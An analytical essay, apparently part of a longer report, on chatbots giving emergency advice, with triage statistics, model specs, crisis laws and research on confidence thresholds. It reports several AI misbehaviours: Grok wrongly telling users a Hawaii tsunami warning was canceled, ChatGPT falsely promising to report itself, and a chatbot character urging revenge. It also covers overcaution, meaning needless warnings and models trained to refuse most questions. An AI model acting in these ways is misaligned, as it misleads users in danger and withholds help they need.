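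Ikeda and colleagues argue that the chatbot overcame his tendency to explain the symptoms away by giving a short order instead of a list of possible diagnoses. That is plausible, but a single case can't show it, because nobody knows what he would have done after reading a list. He might also have called an ambulance at noon without any chatbot, as the pain wasn't going away. The hospital records leave little doubt about the heart attack and the treatment times. The evidence for the chatbot's role is weaker, since the report neither names the product nor reproduces the conversation.

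Such rescues can't show how often chatbots get emergencies right, however many are reported. Suppose 100,000 people ask about chest discomfort and 1,000 of them are having a heart attack. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital will produce 1,000 potential rescue stories and 99,000 trips by people who were not having a heart attack. A chatbot that sends 90% of the real cases and 9% of the others will produce 900 potential rescue stories and 8,910 such trips. Anyone who counts only rescues will prefer the first chatbot, even though it doesn't distinguish heart attacks from other causes of chest discomfort. To calculate a rate, researchers also need to count needless trips and missed cases, as they do in tests of triage accuracy, but they mostly lack this information for ordinary use. Hutnyan (2026) says in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use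 AI on their own.

### Visits that people skipped or brought forward

Surveys can reach people whose stories would never make the news. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland, of whom 519 had used AI before a medical visit. Of those, 144 (27.7%) said they had at some point given up a visit because the AI's answer suggested they didn't need one. 271 (52.2%) said they had booked a visit sooner after using AI, and one person could report both.

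In the *Behavioral Dynamics* survey, only 285 of 2,460 people (11.6%) had deferred or canceled care because of AI advice. Much of the difference from the Polish survey comes from the denominator. Among everyone who had used AI for health advice, the figures are 16.4% in the Polish survey and 18.7% in the *Behavioral Dynamics* survey. The Polish figure may be too low, because people who had never used AI before a visit were not asked the question. That group may well include people who asked a chatbot, felt reassured and never saw a doctor.

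Neither figure measures how often chatbots falsely reassured people, because a person who skipped an appointment for a mild cold counts the same as one who stayed at home with a stroke. The Polish survey did not ask whether the skipped visit would have been necessary.

The Polish sample also differs greatly from the country's population. Wójcik and colleagues recruited mainly through Instagram, and only 4.6% of their respondents were 65 or older, compared with about 25% of Polish adults. Average trust in AI was 1.8 out of 5 among respondents 65 and over and 4.2 among those aged 25 to 34, so the survey probably overstates how many Poles skip medical visits because of what a chatbot tells them. It also provides little evidence about the age group in which heart attacks and strokes are most common.

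### The dispute over patients sent by AI

Some clinicians complain that chatbots send them too many patients. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* (2026) describes an argument about this among pseudonymous Reddit users. One commenter who works on ambulances described taking a patient to hospital who had not been worried until an AI frightened him. While a crew is busy with such a patient, it can't answer a critical call nearby. The patient may also face a large bill for something that a family doctor could have handled.

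An emergency physician replied that he didn't mind such visits, because judging what is an emergency has never been the patient's job. He objected to people who won't accept the result, such as parents who hear that their child is fine and protest that AI said the symptoms meant a brain bleed. A nurse practitioner doubted that anything had changed and thought these were the same patients who used to arrive after reading WebMD, a medical website.

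These positions are more compatible than they sound. A visit can be worthwhile even if it turns up nothing, but the potential harm to other patients calls for stronger grounds for going, especially by ambulance instead of taxi. The parents' protest suggests a problem with the probability the chatbot stated. If it had written "this is probably nothing, but a doctor should look at him", they would still have gone to the same hospital and would have been more willing to believe the doctor.

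Frightening wording can also cause symptoms. MDLinx notes that anxiety can bring on palpitations and a tight chest, which then seem to confirm what the patient has just read.

The dispute is hard to settle because no hospital appears to have published a count of patients who came on a chatbot's advice. Such a count would probably miss many of them, since patients may not tell their doctors that they used a chatbot. When Wójcik and colleagues asked the 519 Polish respondents whether they had told their doctor about using AI, 82.5% said no, and most of those said they feared a bad reaction. The survey did not check that all of these respondents had seen a doctor.

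### Tsunami and wildfire warnings

A chatbot can look up whether a tsunami warning is in force, but it can't examine a patient's lungs. Authorities publish their warnings with the time of issue, so it is also easy to check afterwards whether the chatbot was right about a warning.

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's east coast set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. The authorities issued a warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), Grok told users of the social network X that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had canceled the warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves" and that "Hawaii is safe". In fact, the waves had not yet reached the islands at 3:23 p.m., and the center kept the warning in force until after 10:30 p.m., then downgraded it to an advisory.

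Four minutes after making this claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii. Someone who saw only the first answer had little reason to doubt it, because the exact time made it read like an official bulletin, much as the drone's call sign and altitude had impressed Hourican. Acting on it could have been fatal. Waiting on high ground until the center's website confirmed the cancellation would have taken a few hours. When a user complained, Grok replied "We'll improve accuracy". Like ChatGPT's promise to report itself to OpenAI, this reply did not commit the company to anything. X did not respond to the reporter.

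Users also complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results. One critic called the summary he got "dangerously wrong", but The Star does not quote the summary, so it is unclear how serious the error was. Google said its search results update quickly and that it now shows a dedicated alert feature to people searching for information about the tsunami.

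AI-generated videos also exaggerated the danger that evening. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes videos of enormous waves engulfing coastlines, many of which drew millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond.

Out-of-date information can make an emergency seem more or less dangerous than it is. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reports a test of the official chatbot of Cal Fire, the state's wildfire agency. When reporters asked about the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County, the chatbot said the fire was 50% contained as of June 10. That figure was six days old, and firefighters had since contained 85% of the fire. The old figure made the fire seem more dangerous than it was, but if the fire had been spreading, it would have seemed safer than it was. The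 chatbot gave the date, so a careful reader could see that the figure was old.

The same chatbot could not report evacuation orders. Issac Sanchez, a Cal Fire spokesman, said that when a fire has no orders, the chatbot should answer that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident". Based on six-day-old information, that answer could keep people in a fire's path after an evacuation order. Until the chatbot has live data, it would do better to say that it can't see evacuation orders and tell users where to find them.

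None of these reports identifies anyone who evacuated, stayed or went home because of what a chatbot said, and no such case appears to be on record. The tsunami caused no major damage, so there were no deaths to investigate. Beaty notes that phones in coastal communities had received the official alerts, so many people who read Grok's answer probably had a correct warning on the same screen. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they believed Grok or the alert.

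## The view that users should be sent to emergency help whenever life may be at risk

The Swiss patient stayed at home after ChatGPT gave him a harmless explanation for his symptoms, and Scott Winters alleges that he stayed in his recliner for the same reason. Both men might have seen a doctor sooner if the chatbot had followed a rule of directing users to emergency help whenever their lives may be at risk, even when a harmless cause seems more likely.

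The main argument for this rule is that missing an emergency such as a heart attack can be fatal, while a needless call usually leads only to a lost evening and some worry. An ambulance crew can also examine the patient, which a chatbot can't do. If the chatbot refers a doubtful case, a crew with a heart monitor can start to resolve the doubt within minutes. The chatbot therefore doesn't need to be good at diagnosis, as long as it detects that the cause could be deadly.

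A chatbot with a fixed rule is also less likely to change its advice over a long conversation. According to Winters's complaint, ChatGPT recommended doctors less often the more he used it. A chatbot that followed a rule about repeated dizzy spells would have given him the same advice in July as in June. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to rules. But they accept that rules are harder to manipulate and make most sense when errors have severe consequences, as they do in deadly emergencies.

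### What trauma triage accepts

Emergency medicine already accepts many needless referrals to avoid a few missed cases. Paramedics have to decide whether to take an injured person to a major trauma center or an ordinary hospital. Sending a badly hurt patient to the ordinary hospital is under-triage, and sending a lightly hurt one to the trauma center is over-triage. The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for US trauma centers, has treated up to 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage as acceptable. Some older guidance allowed 50% over-triage.

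The gap reflects the different consequences of each error. Sending someone with a sprained wrist to a trauma team takes up the team's time, but someone with a ruptured spleen who is sent elsewhere may bleed to death while waiting for a transfer. Paramedics who tried to eliminate needless trips would also miss more of the serious injuries, because minor and serious injuries can look alike at the roadside.

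This is good support for preferring false alarms to missed emergencies, but not for accepting an unlimited number of false alarms. The college also sets a limit on over-triage, because a trauma center crowded with minor injuries is slower to treat everyone. Paramedics also see only people whose injuries led somebody to call an ambulance, while most people who mention a headache to a chatbot have nothing seriously wrong.

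### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Anthropic comes close to adopting the rule as a minimum standard. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or provide basic safety information when a situation involves "a risk to human life", regardless of what an operator (a company that builds a product on Claude) has told it. For example, an airline's booking assistant told to discuss only flights should still tell a passenger with chest pain to call an ambulance.

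The text doesn't specify how large the risk must be. Driving to the airport involves some risk to human life, so Claude has to set its own threshold. Because of the word "or", Claude can also offer safety information without a referral.

Other parts of the constitution discourage referring everyone. Askell and Carlsmith count excessive warnings as a failure, and they worry that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever a user brings up an emotional topic could teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They also forbid "creating false urgency", but they list this as a form of manipulation, so it is unclear whether the ban covers an honest false alarm.

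OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm without being "prescriptive about the solution". In one example, a user says there is a gas leak in the kitchen and the smell is getting very strong. The approved answer starts with "you might consider leaving the area immediately" and then suggests contacting the emergency services or the gas provider. This wording is strangely timid, given that the user has already reported a leak, staying could be fatal, and leaving the house takes almost no effort.

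OpenAI's approved answer to someone frightened by a stranger outside their home is much firmer, and its first step is for the user to call the emergency services. OpenAI rejects as "overstepping" an answer in which the model says it is contacting the police itself. That claim could also be false, like ChatGPT's promise to Brooks that it would report itself.

OpenAI departs further from the rule when the model is watching live video. In unclear cases, the model should wait for "sufficient signal" that danger is imminent. It should say nothing when a cook walks away from a lit stove, but speak up once black smoke comes from the pan. An unattended pan can start a fatal fire, so a model that warned users whenever life might be at risk would speak up when the cook walked away.

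The document favors conditional advice for medical questions. In its example, a user gets dizzy when standing up too quickly, and the approved answer explains the usual cause and says to consult a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. Winters, who said he was too dizzy to stand, would have met that condition.

These examples date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rule on imminent harm. The December revision added principles for teenagers, and OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says the model should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

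Both companies also use milder referrals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that ChatGPT shows local crisis resources to users in distress and directs them to emergency help only in the most serious cases. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines. Fiction about suicide can also trigger the banner. A novelist can ignore it and keep writing, so Anthropic can accept many more false alarms with a banner than with a message telling people to call an ambulance.

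OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, includes a theme on emergency referrals. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a model can fail on this theme either by missing an emergency or by escalating unnecessarily. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 482 conversations on the theme. For 453 of them, a majority of the physicians who labeled the conversation chose the same category, with 139 labeled as emergencies, 134 as non-emergencies, and 180 as conditional. In a conditional case, the model can ask for the missing facts or explain which circumstances would make it an emergency.

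A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would be wrong about at least the 134 non-emergencies. The categories don't show how many needless referrals are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. The physicians did not agree on a single category for 29 of the conversations, so no chatbot could have agreed with every physician on all of them.

### What the crisis-referral laws require

California and New York have made some referrals compulsory, but only for suicide and self-harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. A company may not offer one without a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The company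 must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made.

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Its central rule is that an AI companion must have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't explain what is reasonable or what counts as an expression of self-harm. Companies therefore have to decide for themselves how to treat a statement like "I can't do this anymore," which may have nothing to do with suicide.

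The scope of New York's law is unclear. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of an AI companion as a system that remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. A company could argue that its general-purpose chatbot is exempt, even if some users treat it as a therapist.

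Both laws encourage companies to refer too many people rather than too few. In California, someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Neither law penalizes a needless referral. This is probably sensible for hotline numbers, because showing one to someone who doesn't need it does little harm.

Neither law requires a referral for a heart attack, a gas leak or an imagined assassin. If Adam Hourican had lived in New York and told Ani that he had a hammer and was waiting for killers, the law would have required a referral only if he also expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Another bill in the New York State Senate would have required a protocol for users who express possible physical harm to others, which might have covered him, but the enacted law left this out.

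### Why most alarms would be false

The most serious objection to sending everyone who may be in danger to emergency help is that real emergencies are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a real emergency, and a chatbot catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 emergencies and wrongly flag 99,900 other conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

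| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot flags it** | 950 | 99,900 | 100,850 |
| **The chatbot does not flag it** | 50 | 899,100 | 899,150 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

For each person the chatbot sends for help who needs it, it sends about 105 who don't.

Whether this chatbot meets the trauma triage standard of at most 35% over-triage depends on which of two methods researchers use to calculate it. The first measures the share of people without a serious problem who are sent to emergency help, which is 10% for the chatbot. The second measures the share of people sent who turn out to have no serious problem, which is about 99%. To reduce that share to 35%, the chatbot would have to wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 ordinary conversations instead of one in ten.

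Trauma services don't face such a large gap, because serious injuries are common among their patients. If one injured patient in ten is badly hurt, and paramedics catch 95% of those injuries but needlessly send 35% of the other patients, there are only about three needless trips for each necessary one.

The base rate also explains why a chatbot can do very well in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. About half of the HealthBench conversations that physicians labeled as emergencies or non-emergencies were emergencies. The shares are much smaller in everyday use. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. heise online's *ChatGPT* gives 0.01% for messages that show signs of psychosis or mania. The next table applies the same chatbot's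 95% and 10% rates to each of these shares.

| What the chatbot is checking | Share of real cases | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench conversations, leaving out the conditional ones | 51% | 0.1 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users, for signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 70 |
| The example of one emergency in 1,000 conversations | 0.1% | 105 |
| Individual ChatGPT messages, for signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 1,053 |

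OpenAI counted signs of a problem rather than confirmed emergencies, so the shares are only rough guides. But the table shows that what a company chooses to check matters a lot, because a system that checks each message separately has many more chances to raise a false alarm than one that checks a whole week of use together.

The reply to this objection is that a false alarm may do so little harm that one true alarm justifies 105 of them. Suppose again that a life is worth 1,000 lost evenings. If everyone the chatbot flags goes to hospital, they lose 100,850 evenings and save at most 950 lives, which are worth 950,000 evenings. That benefit is more than nine times the loss, even though 99% of the trips are needless. Sending all million people would save only 50 more lives and take up almost 900,000 more evenings, so the chatbot's warnings are useful even though most are false alarms.

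That calculation assumes that going to hospital saves everyone with a real emergency. If it saves only one in ten of them, because the others would survive anyway or arrive too late, the benefit falls to 95,000 evenings and no longer outweighs the drawbacks. The reply works best for conditions where quick action makes a great difference, such as heart attacks and carbon monoxide poisoning.

It also counts only the burden on users, not the harm to patients who wait longer for an ambulance. If one in every 105 needless ambulance trips led to a death elsewhere, the alarms would cause about as many deaths as they could prevent at most. The real rate is probably far lower, but it would rise as more users called. Taking a taxi to the hospital or calling a nurse avoids this harm to other patients.

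A chatbot can reduce false alarms by asking a question before it refers anyone. Suppose the answers let it clear 90% of the false alarms but also lead it to clear 5% of the true ones. About 11 false alarms would remain for each true one, instead of 105, but the chatbot would miss about 48 more emergencies per million conversations. If a life is worth 1,000 evenings, the question does more good than harm, because it saves about 90,000 evenings and the 48 lives are worth 48,000. If a life is worth 2,000 evenings, those lives are worth 96,000, so even a sensible question can do slightly more harm than good when a missed case is deadly.

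### When calling the police is dangerous

A call to the police can do far more harm than ruining an evening. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man from Port St. Lucie, Florida, had been using AI to write a dystopian novel and grew attached to a chatbot character he called Juliet. He had previously been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. In WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*, his father, Kent, says that in mid-April 2025 Juliet told Alex "They are killing me, it hurts" and asked him to take revenge. Alex mourned her as if a real person had died.

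On April 25, Kent told his son Alex that the AI was just an echo chamber, and Alex punched him in the face. Kent called 911. According to the website Suggest, Alex then picked up a kitchen knife and said he would commit "suicide by cop", meaning he would provoke the police into shooting him, and Kent called again to warn the police. While Alex waited outside, he told ChatGPT that he was "dying today", and it replied with crisis counseling resources. When the police arrived, he charged at them with the knife, and they shot and killed him.

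Kent says that the police sent no crisis team and made no attempt to calm his son. The police chief called the shooting justified. In WPTV's *Father of man killed in Port St. Lucie officer-involved shooting*, the chief says the officers had no time to plan a less-than-lethal response, and the station describes a body camera clip that shows Alex charging at them. Both men could be right, since the officers might have had more time if they had known to keep their distance.

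Reports differ on which chatbot was involved. Al-Sibai's *Suicide By Bot* describes a Rolling Stone investigation that used Alex's ChatGPT transcripts, but WPTV quotes Kent calling the AI "Claude". Alex may have used both.

Kent called the police without a chatbot telling him to, and the emergency was real. He had been hit, and his son was ill and, according to later reports, armed. The case weakens the assumption that the professionals who respond can safely judge what each situation requires. Paramedics can leave if they find that a patient's heart is healthy, but officers facing a man with a knife may have only seconds to decide what to do.

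The danger may be greatest for users with the kind of delusions that long chatbot conversations have reinforced. If police had arrived while Hourican was outside with his hammer, he could easily have mistaken them for the killers he was expecting.

This death is a good reason for a chatbot to consider whom it recommends calling, though one case can't show how often such deaths happen, and most police visits end without anyone getting hurt. If nobody is armed or in immediate danger, a crisis line or a relative may be a safer first call than the police. If someone has to call the police, the chatbot can suggest telling the dispatcher about the illness and any weapon, and asking for officers with crisis training. This may not be enough, since Kent reportedly did warn the police.

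### When a referral is too weak

ChatGPT gave Alex Taylor crisis resources, but they did not save him. A referral helps only if the user acts on it, and a phone number is easy to ignore.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist called Harry. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, it gave her a six-step plan that included professional help and 988, the US crisis line. MPR News reports that it is unclear whether she contacted the line. Her mother thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points.

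This referral probably met the standard of the California and New York laws, since she had expressed suicidal thoughts and received the number of a crisis service. But neither her therapist nor the parents she lived with knew she was suicidal. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, says ChatGPT should have explored why the user didn't want to tell anyone. Helping her write an honest message to her therapist might have done more for her than referring her to strangers at a crisis service.

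The annual reports that California will require will give the number of referrals that companies issue, but not how many users called, whether anyone answered or what happened afterwards. A company could therefore double its count by showing each user the same phone number twice, even if the users ignored it both times.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a stronger option called Trusted Contact, which lets a user name someone who agrees to be their emergency contact. If ChatGPT detects talk of self-harm, it encourages the user to reach out to that person and warns that OpenAI may do so too. A small team of trained staff then reviews the situation. If they see a serious safety concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message without any details of the chat. The review should filter out many false alarms before they reach the contact.

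Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, calls the feature a small step in the right direction. Users have to opt in, and they can avoid it by switching to another account. OpenAI did not tell NPR how many people have signed up. Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation when someone is at risk.

That would address the lack of follow-up, but it would take a large staff. MPR News calculates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million people. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 225,000 hours a week, or about 5,600 people working full time, not counting false alarms.

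## The view that more drastic actions demand stronger evidence

People who hold this view think a chatbot can send a user to a doctor on weak evidence, because a needless trip usually wastes an evening. They think it would need very strong evidence before writing anything likely to make a user pick up a hammer, as Adam Hourican did, because a needless attack on a stranger can kill someone. The idea comes from the philosophy of science and is much older than chatbots.

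### Rudner and Douglas on the risk of error

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner wrote that this depends "on how serious a mistake would be" (quoted in Fantl and McGrath, *Pragmatic Encroachment*). He compared a drug that might contain a poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. We should want much better evidence about the drug, because a faulty buckle is only a nuisance.

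"This drug contains no poison" is a reassurance. Rudner's argument therefore requires strong evidence for telling people that they are safe, as well as for some alarms. The statement that would do more harm if it were wrong needs the stronger evidence.

In 2000 the philosopher of science Heather Douglas developed the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, using Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argued that scientists take such risks long before they announce a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study of rats given dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors each time. On the third occasion, seven experts couldn't agree and decided by majority vote.

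When pathologists in dioxin studies see a borderline growth, they have to favor one classification or the other, and Douglas thinks they should consider what happens if they are wrong. If they call every such growth harmless, they will miss some cancers, and regulators who rely on the count may allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancers will make dioxins look worse than they are, and industry may pay for needless rules.

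Chatbots also face borderline cases, such as a tight chest after a large lunch, which could be heartburn or a heart attack. A chatbot's training determines which explanation its reply favors, and the user can't see how close the decision was. This is a problem for Richard Jeffrey's answer to Rudner, that scientists should leave such value judgments to the people who use their results. Douglas replies that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative and never sees many of the choices behind them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. A chatbot's work is more like theirs than like laboratory research.

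Douglas thinks that the harm from a mistake affects only how much evidence is enough, and that the badness of an outcome is not evidence for it. A team of assassins outside would be terrible, but that doesn't make it any more likely that one is there.

### Whether the stakes change what a person knows

Some philosophers go further and think that the stakes can change what a person knows. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, gives the example of a host who has put a peanut butter sandwich on the left side of the fridge and one with a nut-free spread on the right. They look almost the same, but the host remembers the order and would normally know which is which. Then a guest turns out to have a severe peanut allergy. Supporters of pragmatic encroachment say that the host may no longer know that the sandwich on the right is nut-free, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

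Fantl and McGrath defend this conclusion with an argument about a couple deciding whether to wait until Saturday to go to the bank, and the same argument applies to the sandwich. Suppose that people can know things without being certain, and that anyone who knows which option will turn out best has good reason to take it. If the host knows that the sandwich is nut-free, then she knows that serving it will turn out well, so she has good reason to serve it. But she clearly ought to check first, so she doesn't know that it is nut-free.

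The main objection is that only evidence bears on whether a belief is true. The host's evidence hasn't changed, so she still knows what is in the sandwich, and the allergy changes only what she should do. Fantl and McGrath admit that their view has odd consequences. Someone who has checked carefully may not know something that a careless person knows, only because more depends on it for the careful person. In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath examines a compromise in which the host still knows what is in the sandwich, but the stakes are too high for that knowledge to be a good enough reason to act.

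Jason Stanley takes the most radical position, that higher stakes change a person's evidence and even how probable a claim is. Fantl and McGrath find this hard to believe, since placing a large bet on a die doesn't change the chance of rolling a six.

If people should assert only what they know, as many philosophers think, this dispute affects what a chatbot may state. Suppose a chatbot has good but imperfect evidence that a mushroom in a photograph is edible. If Fantl and McGrath are right, it could say so to someone doing a quiz but not to someone about to cook and eat the mushroom. Their opponents would allow the statement in both cases, but would still want the chatbot to tell the cook not to eat the mushroom based on that statement. Both sides would give the cook the same advice, so a company can require stronger evidence for drastic actions without first settling what knowledge is.

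### Thresholds from checking again to using force

The action threshold, C/(rL), makes this view precise. C is the cost of acting, L is the possible loss, and r is the share of that loss that acting prevents.

Suppose a woman has a 5% chance of a clot in her lung, a life again counts as 1,000 evenings (L = 1,000), and treatment averts half the loss. If she goes to hospital, she and others lose the equivalent of 5 evenings, including the fare, the bill and the delay to other patients. Her threshold is therefore 5/(0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. At 5%, going to hospital saves 0.05 × 500 = 25 evenings on average and loses 5, so she should go.

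Now suppose there is a 5% chance that killers are waiting outside a man's house. L is again 1,000, and going out with a hammer would again avert half the loss. But going out has a one in ten chance of killing an innocent passerby, which puts C at 100. His threshold is 100/500, or 20%. At 5%, going out would save the same 25 evenings on average but lose 100, so he should stay inside.

Even 20% is too low, because that figure comes from comparing going outside only with doing nothing. He could also lock the door and call the police. If that prevents 40% of the loss and takes away 5 evenings, going outside with the hammer prevents only another 10%, or 100 evenings, and takes away another 95. He would have to be more than 95% sure that the killers were real before going outside became the better choice.

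The table below applies the same method to six actions, using invented figures for the loss each one causes. Each row compares an action with doing nothing, on the assumption that the action averts half of a loss of 1,000 evenings, if only by leading to help in time. The fourth column gives the strength of evidence needed when the base rate is one in 1,000. "10 times" means that the evidence must be ten times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't.

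| Action | Cost in evenings | Threshold | Evidence needed | Worth doing at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check again | 0.05 | 0.01% | None beyond the base rate | Yes |
| Ring a helpline | 0.25 | 0.05% | None beyond the base rate | Yes |
| Go to hospital | 5 | 1% | About 10 times | Yes |
| Evacuate for a few days | 10 | 2% | About 20 times | Yes |
| Accuse someone | 50 | 10% | About 110 times | No |
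| Use force | 100 | 20% | About 250 times | No |

Which actions are more drastic can depend on the circumstances. Walking out of a kitchen that smells of gas takes a minute, while moving frail patients out of a nursing home can kill some of them. Accusing a neighbor privately to a doctor does much less damage than posting the accusation online with the neighbor's full name.

The last two actions also differ from the others in who is harmed by a mistake. A user who goes to hospital for nothing mostly wastes her own time, and she agreed to go. A neighbor whom a user accuses or attacks had no say in the decision and isn't in the conversation to give his side.

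### Answering only above a stated confidence

Machine-learning researchers have proposed a similar rule for deciding when a language model should answer a question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when uncertain partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, only one gave any credit for "I don't know".

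"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 9 points for t = 0.9 and 1 point for t = 0.5.

To see why this works, let q be the probability that the model's answer is right. Its average score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

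Since t is less than 1, the denominator is positive, so the expected score is above zero only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the expected score for answering is 0.5 if the model is 95% sure and -1 if it is 80% sure.

This is the action threshold in another form. A person who acts gains rL − C if the danger is real and loses C if it isn't. The ratio of loss to gain is C/(rL − C), and setting this equal to t/(1 − t) gives t = C/(rL). For the hospital visit, the gain is 495 evenings and the loss is 5, so t is 1%. For the hammer, the gain is 400 and the loss is 100, so t is 20%.

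A low confidence target encourages a model to answer. At a target of 1%, a chatbot should recommend the hospital even if 98 in 100 such trips turn out to be needless. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) includes some test prompts that favor answering and others that favor refusing. In one setting, a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1. If refusing scores zero, a model should answer whenever it is more than 11% sure, so even a blind guess is worthwhile on a question with four options. Another setting gives 1 point for a right answer and takes away 8 for a wrong one, so the model should be at least 89% sure before answering.

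Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the likely real-world harm. They think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the users, so they propose stating a confidence target in each question, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. That is reasonable for an exam, but in an emergency a chatbot needs to work out the target from what the user might do, and the proposal doesn't provide a way to do this.

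Stating the penalty for a wrong answer did not work well on the leading models of 2025. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many points a wrong answer would lose, and raised the penalty as high as 100. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong scores about −9 points per question, whereas refusing every question scores zero. Newer models may respond better to such instructions.

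Training with penalties had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems. When they raised the penalty from 0 to 10, its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it declined to answer about a third of the problems. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made another model stop answering altogether.

Each of those models was trained for one penalty, but a chatbot would need to adjust to different stakes from one message to the next. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attempt to train one model to do this, using the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed and a random target for each question. The attempt failed because the model refused about as often whatever the target was.

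*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training method. The method compares several answers to the same question and divides their scores by how much the scores vary. If the answers include only two outcomes, such as wrong answers and refusals, this division gives a large penalty the same effect as a small one, so the model can't learn the difference. He and colleagues removed the division and shrank the largest penalties. When they raised the confidence target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their small model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%.

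This shows that one model can learn to be more careful when told to be, although 81% is still short of the 90% target. The model met every target on school mathematics but fell short by an average of 38 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge. A question about who is outside a user's house is more like the second test, because reasoning can't supply the missing fact. Both teams used questions with known answers, so their results don't show how such a model would respond to a frightened person.

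### Why implausibility is a poor test

Training chatbots to reject any claim that sounds absurd would be a simpler policy, but it would make them reject some true claims. It might have stopped ChatGPT from telling Allan Brooks that he had found a way to break the encryption that protects banks. But on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A chatbot trained to reject absurd-sounding claims would have wrongly dismissed this one.

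The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2. The companies are also moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Outsiders can't test the findings because the companies are withholding their methods. For now the public has to rely on the companies and the government, whose statements and actions are still much better evidence than one chatbot's repeated assurances to one user.

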